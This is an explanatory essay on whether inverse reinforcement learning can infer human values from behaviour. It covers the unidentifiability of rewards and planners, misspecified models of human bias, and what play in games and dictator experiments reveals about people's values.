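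Mindermann and Armstrong make this task as easy as they can. They assume that the observer knows how the game works and exactly what the player does in every state, so further recordings would add nothing, and that the player always does the same thing in the same state. Even then, every possible reward function fits the player's behaviour, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that returns the player's actual policy whatever the reward is. The player who keeps nearly every onion could therefore be devoted to the partner but have a planner that leads to keeping onions regardless.

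The theorem also shows that any planner that can produce the behaviour will produce it for some reward function. An observer who settles on such a planner can therefore always find a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the planner is right.

When players choose well, a researcher can remove much of the ambiguity about their goals by changing the kitchen. That may not work when players could be making mistakes, because whatever they do in the new kitchen, some planner could produce that behaviour too. A player who stops sharing once the partner's pot is full may care about the partner's score, or may be following a planner that ignores rewards and has that change built in.

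### Three absurd explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong describe three decompositions that fit any behaviour perfectly and that nobody would believe. For the player who shares only when their own pot is full, they work like this:

- **The indifferent planner with a reward of zero.** This planner returns the player's policy for every reward function, so it returns it for a reward of zero too. The player wants nothing and plays this way anyway.
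- **The greedy planner with a reward for whatever the player did.** The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Give a reward of 1 to the action the player takes in each state and 0 to all the others. The player's own action is then always the highest, so the greedy planner picks it.
- **The anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward.** This planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Give −1 to the action the player takes and 0 to the others, and the player's own action is always the lowest. The player hates everything they do and does it every time.

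| State | What the player does | Greedy pair: rewards for cooking and sharing | Anti-greedy pair: rewards for cooking and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pot has room | cooks | 1 and 0 | −1 and 0 |
| Own pot is full | shares | 0 and 1 | 0 and −1 |

The greedy pair resembles the reward of log *π*(*a* | *s*), which also fits any play.

The sign change in the anti-greedy pair works for any decomposition. Define −*p* as the planner that responds to any reward as *p* would respond to its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*, because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose the sensible explanation is that a player likes making soup, mildly likes helping and is sometimes careless. The mirror-image explanation is that the player dislikes both and is extremely bad at avoiding them. A machine acting on the mirror-image explanation would try to stop the player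 from getting what they want.

### How much a machine could lose

The cost of acting on the wrong reward is called regret. It is the gap between the best total available under the true reward and the total that the machine's policy collects:

Reg(*π*, *R*) = *V*(best policy for *R*, *R*) − *V*(*π*, *R*),

where *V*(*π*, *R*) is the expected total of *R* under policy *π*. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Mindermann and Armstrong apply it to a machine that knows nothing about the player's planner. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

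An example with a reward and its negative shows why. Suppose a machine has ten onions to give away or keep. Giving one away is worth either 1 or −1 to the person it serves, and keeping one is worth 0. If the machine gives away all ten, it loses nothing in the first case and 10 in the second. If it keeps them all, it loses 10 in the first case and nothing in the second. If it gives away five, it loses 5 either way. The two losses, or regrets, always add up to 10, so the machine can't get the larger one below 5. For any reward and its negative, the two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst totals, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

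This is a worst case, and a machine with good reason to think people usually like being given onions would do much better on average. The recordings alone can't provide that reason, since they fit both cases. In their introduction, Mindermann and Armstrong call the potential regret "near-maximal", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports, since it guarantees only half the maximum.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

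An obvious response is to reject the absurd explanations as contrived. When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

By this measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applying the planner to the reward must produce the player's policy, so no decomposition that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The three absurd ones are close to this minimum length, because each can be written as that description plus a few short instructions, such as "return this policy for any reward" or "give 1 for whatever this policy does".

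The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the true explanation and every other explanation takes millions. Mindermann and Armstrong rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign, add little length. They acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

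The same condition implies that an explanation and its mirror image have similar lengths, since they differ by two minus signs. Even a small difference can matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits would matter a lot. But which of the two is shorter depends on the language they are written in, not on what the player wants.

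Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a sensible explanation would be much longer than the absurd ones, because a full account of the planner would have to include the strength of each of a person's biases in each situation. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. The argument is plausible, but Mindermann and Armstrong present its conclusion as an informal conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, it would still be hard to reject mirror images by preferring simpler explanations.

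| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner | Theorem |
| The three absurd decompositions fit any behaviour | Theorem |
| Some reward gives the machine at least half the worst possible regret | Theorem, from Everitt and colleagues |
| The absurd decompositions are among the simplest | Proved for a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition |
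| A decomposition and its mirror image are about equally simple | Proved under the same condition |
| The sensible decomposition is much more complex than the absurd ones | Conjecture |

### What people assume about one another

People do work out what others want, and they often agree. Most people who saw a father leave his queen where his six-year-old daughter could take it would conclude he was being kind. Few would think he had forgotten how the pieces move, and nobody would think he hated her but failed to act on it.

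Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and attribute it to shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonably sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone, since the theorem applies to human observers too. On this view, a machine given similar assumptions could learn values from behaviour. They hope that a few simple assumptions and enough data would be sufficient.

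That seems a reasonable hope, but it leaves open whose assumptions to use. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An assumption that seems obvious to researchers could therefore misrepresent players from another culture. This would be a particular problem for a study like Oliveira and colleagues', which compares cultural groups using one theory of how everybody chooses.

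### Putting known biases into the model

One kind of normative assumption is a list of mistakes that people are known to make. Someone offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days will typically wait the extra day. Thirty days later, the same person may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal, because the extra day multiplies the value by the same *γ* whenever it occurs. Hyperbolic discounting can produce it, commonly by dividing the value of a reward that is *t* days away by 1 + *kt*. If *k* is 0.2, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth about 92. Thirty days earlier, they are worth about 14.3 and 15.3, so the person prefers the $110.

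A program that assumed ordinary discounting would have to treat one of the two choices as a mistake. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman instead used Bayesian inference to jointly estimate a person's preferences and biases, including this one, as Mindermann and Armstrong describe. This is possible because the program includes only a few planners. It leaves out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, which rules out most of the absurd explanations.

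A program that is given a list of possible mistakes can misread a player whose real mistake isn't on it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but a program that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. Shah and colleagues joke that such a program might delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

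### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the planner instead of choosing it from a list. They used a neural network as the planner and trained it on 8,000 demonstrations by simulated players in small grid worlds, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some players chose perfectly. Others discounted future rewards hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or underestimated or overestimated their chance of slipping off course. Each type also had a noisy version.

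Because any planner can fit any behaviour, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that a player plans in the same way in similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the machine the players' rewards in 7,000 of the tasks, and it learned from those how the players planned, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards, but trained the network to imitate a perfect planner before adjusting it to the data, which amounts to assuming that players are close to optimal.

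The table shows the reward a machine could earn by acting on its inferences, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all types of player.

| Planner used for the inference | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% |

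The result in the last row is expected from the theorem. With nothing to favour sensible planners, the learned rewards were almost worthless, although this version often predicted the players' moves in new mazes better than the others.

Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. For a perfect player, exact planning raised the reward to 98.1%, compared with less than 89% for either learned planner. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Better networks may have changed this since 2019, but the experiment was also limited to simulated players, each with one consistent bias.

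A cooking study could try the version with known rewards. In some rounds, researchers could pay players well for each soup, so that the players' goal was fairly sure, and use those rounds to model how players plan, including their mistakes. They could then use that model to interpret rounds with a partner who keeps calling for help. This would only work if people made the same mistakes in both kinds of rounds, and someone who plans well when making soup may plan badly when a partner keeps calling for help.

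### Mistakes can reveal more than perfect play

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a player's irrationality can help an observer infer the player's goals, if the observer understands that irrationality. Suppose a cooked onion is worth 3.33 to a player. A perfect player will cook every onion whether sharing is worth 1 or 3, so an observer can't tell which value is right. A Boltzmann player with *β* = 1 shares about 9 onions out of 100 if sharing is worth 1, and about 42 if it is worth 3, so the observer can use how often they share to infer how close the two options are in value.

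Systematic mistakes can help in the same way. In a driving simulation, each driver had to merge between two other cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly whatever they cared about, so watching them gave almost no information about their rewards. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed swerved off the road to overtake. Watching the three-step drivers removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about which of four reward functions they had.

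Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. Seven of them, at some level of severity, made the player's rewards easier to infer than perfect play did. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

To infer a player's goals from flawed play, the observer has to know what the mistake is. When Chan and colleagues inferred the rewards of biased players with the standard Boltzmann model, the result could be worse than relying on the prior alone. In one example, a short-sighted player goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An observer using the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

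A model of a player's biases doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength still gave much better results than the Boltzmann model. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. These results are encouraging, but the players were all simulated, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check whether the inferred one is right.

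### How far a small error can spread

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming unlimited data. A method that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error. A method that uses the Boltzmann model tolerates some. If a player takes the best action more often than any other and every action at least occasionally, the inferred reward will still recommend the right behaviour in that environment, even if the player doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula. If the reward must also rank all the less-than-best policies correctly, the only error the method can tolerate is a wrong value of *β*.

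A systematic bias violates even the more lenient condition when it makes the wrong action the most common one. For example, a cook who never looks at their partner's half of the kitchen will usually cook when, by their own standards, they should share.

In these results, any difference in the ranking of policies, however small, counts as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same two researchers instead measured the distance between reward functions, which is 0 when two rewards rank every policy in the same order and 1 when they are exact opposites. The researchers proved that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to an inferred reward at nearly the maximum distance from the true one.

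This can happen when a player has almost no preference. If sharing is worth 0.001 more than cooking and *β* is 1, the player shares about 50,025 of 100,000 onions. If it is worth 0.001 less, they share about 49,975. A few extra slips would reverse the inferred preference, and a machine acting on it might share every onion or none. The player in this example would hardly mind, so the distance exaggerates the harm. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that others might allow weaker guarantees.

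Their result about the discount factor is more worrying, because researchers usually pick *γ* somewhat arbitrarily and estimates of people's patience vary widely. If the program's *γ* differs even slightly from the player's, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will be even roughly right. In the earlier example of the returned favour, *γ* was 0.9, sharing was worth 9 and cooking was worth 5. If a program assumes 0.91, rewards of −910 for leaving the onion and 1,010 for getting the favour back would fit, since −910 + 0.91 × 1,010 is about 9. But with the player's real *γ* of 0.9, these rewards make sharing worth −1, so a machine using that *γ* would cook instead.

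No sensibly designed program would choose such enormous rewards if smaller ones fitted equally well. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward remains among them. The theorem shows that nothing in the play itself prevents the error, but it doesn't measure how often a typical program would make it.

The same result holds for *P*, the probabilities of what happens after each action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends both conclusions to most models of behaviour.

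According to that paper, this is because behaviour usually depends only on an action's average reward. A program can therefore move reward between the possible outcomes without changing the fit, as long as the average under its own *P* stays the same. For example, players who expect a grateful human partner assume a different *P* from the one in a program that simulates a scripted cook.

A wrong *β* does not change the ranking of policies, so it does no harm by this measure, but it still affects estimates of how much sharing is worth.

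Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also show that small, adversarially chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. But they identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so that improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error. They support this with experiments on simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the conditions include a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and a technical property that nobody has shown to be common. Better models of people are probably still worth having, but researchers can't yet say how accurate a model must be before the rewards inferred with it are safe to use.

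### Players who are still learning the game

Most methods also assume a player's policy stays the same throughout the recording, but someone in their first minute of a new game is still learning what the actions do. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated such players in a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. When the observer assumed the player already knew the game, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. The earliest demonstrations were the most misleading.

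An observer who allows for learning may find out more from a beginner than from an expert. Giles and Chan describe a game with two buttons, each of which delivers an apple or a banana. If both buttons deliver either fruit half the time, an expert has no reason to prefer one, so the observer can't infer the expert's tastes from their choices. A beginner doesn't know the odds, so after getting an apple, one who likes apples tends to press the same button again, while one who prefers bananas tends to try the other. The observer doesn't need to know exactly how the player learns. In the grid world, somewhat inaccurate models of learning still gave the true reward a probability of 20% or more in many cases.

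Giles and Chan note that their results support the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. In the cooking study, the program learned only from Round 1. Some players who kept every onion in that round may still have been learning the game, but the program would have inferred a low reward for sharing from their play. Using a later round would reduce this problem but create another, because by then the partner's behaviour had changed how much people shared.

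### Limiting the mistakes instead of modelling them

Kim and colleagues specify only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short, so they don't need a detailed model of mistakes. They point out that methods that look for the most probable reward tend to favour whatever people do often, even when it is a mistake. They construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method keeps a fixed error, while their own method could use the same data to get arbitrarily close to the right rewards.

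They also prove that a group of imperfect demonstrators can be enough to identify the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if none of them comes close to that behaviour. The demonstrators' shortcomings must be varied enough that every seriously wrong reward makes at least one demonstrator look worse than that demonstrator's limit allows. Experiments in grid worlds and in fine-tuning language models were consistent with the theory.

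The researcher still has to set the limits. A limit that is too strict may rule out the true reward, while one that is too loose leaves many wrong ones. A reward that is the same for every action always passes, so Kim and colleagues add rules for choosing among the remaining rewards. In a contest to make the most soup, a researcher could estimate the limits from the scores. But to study altruism this way, the researcher would have to specify how far each player falls short of what that player wants before knowing what the player wants.

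## Whether conduct in a game shows what a player values outside it

A player may want something only for the 60 seconds they spend in the game's kitchen. Knowing what they wanted there therefore doesn't establish what they value outside the game, even if new layouts have separated their possible motives and a good model of their mistakes has separated those mistakes from their goals.

### Trying hard to win without caring about winning

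The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A marathon runner tries to reach the finish line but wouldn't take a taxi there. Basketball players don't use a ladder to put the ball through the hoop when no game is on. Players accept a game's goal and rules together because they want the activity these make possible.

In *Games and the art of agency* (2019), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains that Suits's definition allows for different reasons to try to win. In what Nguyen calls achievement play, people want to win, or want something that winning brings, such as money. In striving play, they temporarily take up the aim of winning because they want the struggle. Someone who plays poker for the money and the fun is doing both.

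For a striving player, winning is a "disposable end". Friends open a new board game and read that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. None of them wanted green tokens before, but half an hour later they may be trying hard to get them. When the game ends, they put the tokens away and forget about them.

Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. He enjoys the games only if he tries wholeheartedly to win, but he doesn't particularly care about beating her. He imagines that they are evenly matched and that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. Someone who wanted to win as often as possible would accept, but Nguyen argues that it would be reasonable to refuse because the lessons would make the games one-sided.

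An IRL program given only a recording of the match, in which he chases difficult balls, would infer a reward function with a large weight on winning rallies. It would infer much the same function from a professional who needed the prize money. Either function would predict that the player accepts the lessons.

His refusal of lessons, once added to the data, shows that something else matters to him, but the refusal is hard to fit into the same reward function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the couple play 100 games a year. He now wins 50, and 80 of the games are close. With lessons he would win 90, but only 20 would be close. If *a* is his reward for a win and *b* is his reward for a close game, lessons would change his yearly total by 40*a* − 60*b*. He refuses them, so *b* must be at least two thirds of *a*.

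Suppose he is well ahead in one of these games. If he keeps trying, he has a 95% chance of winning and a 20% chance of a close finish. If he eases off, the chances become 75% and 80%. He loses 0.2*a* and gains 0.6*b* by easing off, so it is worthwhile whenever *b* is more than a third of *a*. Any positive weights that explain the refusal therefore predict that he will ease off when ahead, but he doesn't.

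A program could fit both facts by rewarding a win on court and giving it no value off court. This is roughly Nguyen's account in mathematical form. The weight on winning would then predict his shots well, but it would tell an observer nothing about what he wants after he puts the racquet away. (A reward for trying wholeheartedly might also fit, but a camera can't record that directly.)

In some games, players try to prevent the outcome they hope for. In Twister, everyone tries to keep their balance, but the best part is when they all fall over. The fall is funny only if the players were really trying to stay up. A reward function fitted to their movements would penalise falling, even though it is the part they enjoy most.

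Even a gift made during a game can be misleading evidence of what a player values. A friend of Nguyen's was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son. Whenever the father was about to go bankrupt, the boy offered him free cash so that he could enjoy bankrupting him again. A program that measured altruism by counting gifts would rate the boy as highly altruistic.

### How separate a game is from the rest of life

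The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2023) argues in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"* that the boundary between a game and the rest of life is usually quite permeable. This matters because nobody could learn much about a player's values from a match if the aims people adopt in games always stayed there. In her experience, even skilled and absorbed players keep noticing how the others feel, and this affects which moves appeal to them. She hates Monopoly partly because playing it shows that her real character includes an ability to enjoy ruining people. She also mentions *Train*, a board game by Brenda Romero in which players move yellow pieces efficiently along a track. When they realise that the pieces represent prisoners on their way to concentration camps, they feel complicit, although they have only moved pieces on a board.

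*Train* also shows why an observer needs to know what players believe. The same efficient move means something different once a player realises what the pieces stand for, but a record of the board would not show that difference.

Camp's view implies that some of a player's ordinary concerns affect the moves, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn values from play, but the amount varies. By her account, people drift between playing for the struggle and playing to win, sometimes without meaning to, so two similar moves in one match may have different motives. She also doubts that a person has one fixed set of aims, and compares people to chameleons who change how they interpret and act as they move between settings. If she is right, an inferred reward might accurately describe one of these ways of acting, and more recordings from the same game would never reveal the others.

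Elijah Millgram (2023), in *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, is more worried by what games leave out. People keep and play games they enjoy, so the kinds of decision that make for bad games rarely appear in them. One of these is deciding what matters. A chess player who arranges the pawns in a pretty pattern for its own sake has stopped playing chess. Another is renegotiating the rules. A player who asks to move a pawn like a knight, even once, can expect the opponent to be disappointed.

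Games also limit which considerations can change a player's mind. In chess, danger to the queen is a good reason not to make a move, but the fact that castles are ugly relics of feudalism is not. Outside games, almost anything may turn out to matter. Millgram had good reasons for a trip abroad until a new quarantine rule forced him to spend it in isolation. Such surprises sometimes make people reconsider what they want, as well as how to get it.

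This matters for learning values because a value is something a person would endorse on reflection, and games give players little chance to reflect on their aims. In the cooking game, for example, players couldn't stop and suggest pooling the two scores, so a player who thought that was the fair solution had no way to show it.

Nick Riggle (2021), in *Comments on Thi Nguyen's Games*, questions whether striving players care about winning at all, even temporarily. He thinks caring involves a commitment to go on wanting something, so "temporary caring" is close to a contradiction. Perhaps players only imagine that they care. A bored oboe student might keep practising scales by imagining that she cares about them as much as she cares about mastering a Bach concerto.

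Nguyen had already argued that striving play differs from acting, because actors don't usually have their characters' desires, while players usually do want to win. Riggle replies that this confuses imagining that winning is a goal with imagining that one cares about it. Winning really is a goal, and most people like winning, but they can like it without caring much about it.

The disagreement makes little difference to someone who has only a recording, because the player makes the same moves either way. On both accounts, a player can badly want to win during the match and hardly care about winning afterwards. The accounts differ more over what happens when play breaks down. Riggle says that if a friend starts crying in the middle of a game, the agreement to imagine together has ended and the ordinary duty to respond applies. The other player's response would be much better evidence of kindness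 than the hour of play before it.

### What gets into a game and what gets out

*Games Unlike Life* (Nguyen, 2023), a reply to Camp and Millgram, accepts Camp's point that outside concerns often enter a game. Players who are mostly absorbed may still check now and then how everyone is doing, and someone who sees that a friend is miserable may avoid the move that would leave the friend with nothing interesting to do.

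But he insists that his wish to wreck his wife's plans in the card game *Res Arcana* has no force once the game is over. He describes bringing cushions to a friend with a bad back while planning the move that would destroy her position. He doesn't have to weigh her comfort against winning, because he wants to win only within the game and only for the sake of a good evening.

If Nguyen is right, ruthlessness in a competitive game is weak evidence of how someone treats people elsewhere, because it is part of trying to win. Kindness that makes a player lose is stronger evidence, since the player has acted against the aim they took on for the game. Even then, an observer would have to rule out reasons like the Monopoly-playing boy's.

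Nguyen replies to Millgram that people reflect on their aims when they choose between games, even if they can't do so during one. He describes four climbers on the same indoor route. One is training her footwork, say, another enjoys moving gracefully, another is showing off to friends, and the last wants to complete every route in the gym. All four are trying to reach the top, so an observer could tell them apart more easily by watching which route each one tries next than by watching this climb.

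Records of which games people pick, repeat and abandon could therefore be more informative than the moves they make. The refusal of the racquetball lessons is one example. Designed experiments usually lack such evidence, since the researchers choose the game and pay people to play it. Millgram anticipates the reply and accepts part of it, but he doubts that most people use games so reflectively, pointing out that most visitors to a library go straight to the book they came for.

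### Looking at the choices that rules leave open

Nguyen also describes in more detail what a game decides for its players and what it leaves to them. The rules of basketball determine whom players should help and hinder, so passing the ball to a team-mate is no evidence of friendship. They leave open whether to play flashily or carefully. Nguyen likes chaos and makes overambitious plans that collapse, while his friend Andrew likes order and makes plans that nobody can interrupt. Both are like this outside games too. Neither could show it in *Canabalt*, a video game in which the player can only time jumps.

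This suggests that anyone designing a game to learn about values should study the choices the rules leave open and ignore those they dictate. In the cooking game, putting onions into the pot reveals very little because the game requires it, whereas players can choose whether to leave an onion for their partner.

However, convention can rule out a choice that the rules allow. Few competitive games have a rule against going easy on one's wife, but Nguyen thinks many players would feel that doing so spoiled the game. The custom of setting sympathy aside is so familiar that people hardly notice it.

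The cooking game gave each cook a separate score, so a player could have seen the other cook as a rival, set sympathy aside and kept the onions. An equally generous player who saw the other cook as a neighbour might have shared them. If Latino players were less inclined than White players to treat the round as a contest, this could account for part of the difference in sharing that Oliveira and colleagues found. Telling players that nobody wins or loses would reduce the ambiguity, although it might also hint that they ought to share.

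Role-playing video games let players make larger moral choices, because they can often finish the story whether they are kind or cruel. Weaver and Lewis (2012), in *Mirrored Morality*, asked 75 people to complete a questionnaire about their moral views and then play the first act of *Fallout 3*. Most players treated the game's characters much as they would treat real people. Those who behaved antisocially felt more guilt but did not enjoy the game less.

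The guilt fits Camp's view that people apply their ordinary standards in games. But a tendency that most players share doesn't help a program distinguish one player from another, which it must do to learn a particular person's values. Answers to a questionnaire are also different from conduct outside the game. And someone who is kind on the first playthrough may be cruel on the second just to see the rest of the story.

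Camp cites research on online role-playing games in which more prosocial players felt more responsible for what happened in the game, and skilled young men seemed more likely to play antisocially. These patterns could come from the players' values or from differences in what they find entertaining.

### Giving when taking is possible

The dictator game, used by economists, leaves the player's choice almost completely open. One person receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to an anonymous stranger. Nobody wins, the stranger can't respond, and the two never meet. More than 60% of people typically give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money. Many economists took this as evidence that people care about fairness or about other people's welfare.

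*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested this by changing the dictators' options. List recruited students at the University of Maryland and put the dictators and their partners in separate rooms. Everyone received $5, and each dictator received another $5. In the standard version, dictators could give away any part of the extra $5, in steps of 50 cents. In the second version they could also take $1 from their partner, and in the third they could take up to $5. The fourth matched the third, except that everyone first earned the money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. Each dictator took part in only one version.

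| Options | Dictators | Gave something | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding one option to the dictator game halved the share of people who gave. When dictators could take as much as they could give, they took about $2.50 on average, and half of them took at least $4.50.

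This is hard to explain if people care only about how much money each person ends up with. Economists usually assume that such preferences have a single peak, meaning that a person likes a split less the further it is from their favourite. If someone gives $1 when they could have given nothing, their favourite split involves giving something. Taking $1 is further from that split than giving nothing, so the chance to take shouldn't tempt them.

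Many of the dictators took less than they could have, so they weren't simply greedy either. When both people had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took anything, and only 13 of the 47 took. They seem to have cared about something besides their own gain, but the amount they gave in the standard game was a poor measure of it.

*Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008) reports three earlier experiments with British students that support the same conclusion under stricter anonymity. Dictators sat apart, the experimenter left before they decided, and the assistants who paid them didn't know what the experiment was about. In the first experiment, both people had £6, and each £1 a dictator gave up was worth £2 to the partner. In the second, dictators had £11 and partners had £4. In both, one group could only give, and another could give the same amounts or take up to £2. In the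 third, dictators had £10 and partners had £5. One group could give up to £3, and the other could take up to £3 but not give.

| Experiment | When taking was impossible | When taking was possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 26 gave (23%) | 1 of 29 gave (3%) |
| 2 | 23 of 33 gave (70%) | 15 of 32 gave (47%) |
| 3 | 17 of 31 gave (55%) | 5 of 29 took nothing (17%) |

In the third experiment, people who like to give should have taken nothing when giving was impossible, since that was the most generous option left, but far too few did. Bardsley estimates that 69% of the givers would have taken money in the other group, though the groups were so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 34% to 93%. The difference in the second experiment is weak evidence by itself, because it was significant only at the 10% level. Together with the results from List's larger groups, though, the three experiments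 are convincing evidence that the available options affect whether people give.

It is less clear why they do so, and Bardsley considers several explanations. People may look for clues about what the experimenter expects. If the only possible actions are to give or to do nothing, the experiment seems to be about giving, and a cooperative participant gives. He thinks his data favour this explanation. People may also judge how kind an action is by comparing it with the alternatives. Giving nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do in the standard game, but it looks almost generous to someone who could have taken £3. In the third experiment, the group that could take made choices much like the other group's, but shifted towards taking. He finds random mistakes an implausible explanation, because the sums are so simple that people could hardly confuse giving with taking.

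The first explanation would be a bigger problem for learning values from play, since it implies that giving is mostly a response to being in an experiment. If people instead judge kindness by comparing the available options, giving does express a wish to be kind, but a researcher has to take those options into account to measure it.

### One player and two inferred rewards

List and Bardsley put different people in each version, so their results don't show how any one person's choices would change between versions. A hypothetical player can illustrate what would happen to IRL if people judge kindness by comparison.

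Suppose this player always picks the option one fifth of the way from the meanest to the kindest. With List's amounts, the standard options run from giving nothing to giving $5, so the player gives $1. When the options run from taking $5 to giving $5, a range of $10, the same rule leads the player to take $3.

A researcher who doesn't know the rule might assume that the player cares about the two final amounts of money. If *x* is the amount given, the player ends up with 10 − *x* dollars and the partner with 5 + *x*. A common form for the reward, in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before, is

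*r*(*x*) = ln(10 − *x*) + *w* ln(5 + *x*),

where *w* is the weight on the partner's money. The reward is highest where its slope is zero, so the player's choice determines the weight:

*w* = (5 + *x*) / (10 − *x*).

| Options | Player's choice | Final amounts (player, partner) | Inferred *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | gives $1 | $9, $6 | 0.67 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | takes $3 | $13, $2 | 0.15 |

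The same person seems to care more than four times as much about the partner's money in the standard game as in the version that allows taking. Neither estimate correctly predicts what the player does in the other version. A machine that had learned 0.67 from the standard game would predict that the player still gives $1 when taking is possible, while one that had learned 0.15 from the taking version would predict that the player gives nothing in the standard game.

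A researcher with records from both versions could see that no single *w* fits and could add a feature for an action's position among the options. That would solve the problem for this player, but using the machine outside the laboratory would require somebody to decide which options the person has in mind in ordinary life.

In the kitchen, a wall separated the two cooks' halves, so neither could take from the other's pot. This made their choice closer to List's standard version than to the others. If researchers added a way to steal onions, some players who had shared might stop sharing or even start stealing. The inferred reward for helping would then fall, even though the players themselves had not changed.

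### Norms, scrutiny and stakes

List explains his results with a framework that he developed with the economist Steven Levitt. In simplified form, the worth of an action is the sum of two parts:

*U* = *W* + *M*,

where *W* is what the action does for the person's wealth and *M* is how good or bad the person feels about it morally. The second part depends on the norms that seem to apply, on how closely others are watching and on how much is at stake, as well as on the person.

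In the standard dictator game, someone in authority gives a player money and then asks whether they would like to share it, which makes a gift seem expected. Adding an option to take the partner's money changes that expectation, and keeping everything no longer looks like the selfish choice. When the partner has earned the money, taking it feels more like theft.

List uses the framework to estimate how much taking bothers people, much as a detour in the kitchen sets a limit on the reward for sharing. For someone who takes $5, the moral cost must be less than $5. Nearly twice as many people took $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the limit. If the moral cost is the same whatever the amount taken, it must be below $5 for many more people than it is below $1. This comparison also assumes that the groups were alike.

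The framework shows how a program could mistake a change in the situation for a difference between people. Suppose keeping $2 feels as bad as losing $3 when an experimenter is watching, and as bad as losing $1 when nobody is. The same person gives the $2 away when watched and keeps it when unwatched. An IRL program with no feature for the experimenter's presence would infer two different rewards for giving.

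Raising the stakes could also reverse the choice. If the sum were $2,000, the person would probably feel worse about keeping it, but perhaps not a thousand times worse, and might keep it even with the experimenter in the room. The cooking study was at the other extreme because pay was flat, so even a very slight wish to be helpful, or to look helpful, could have produced a gift.

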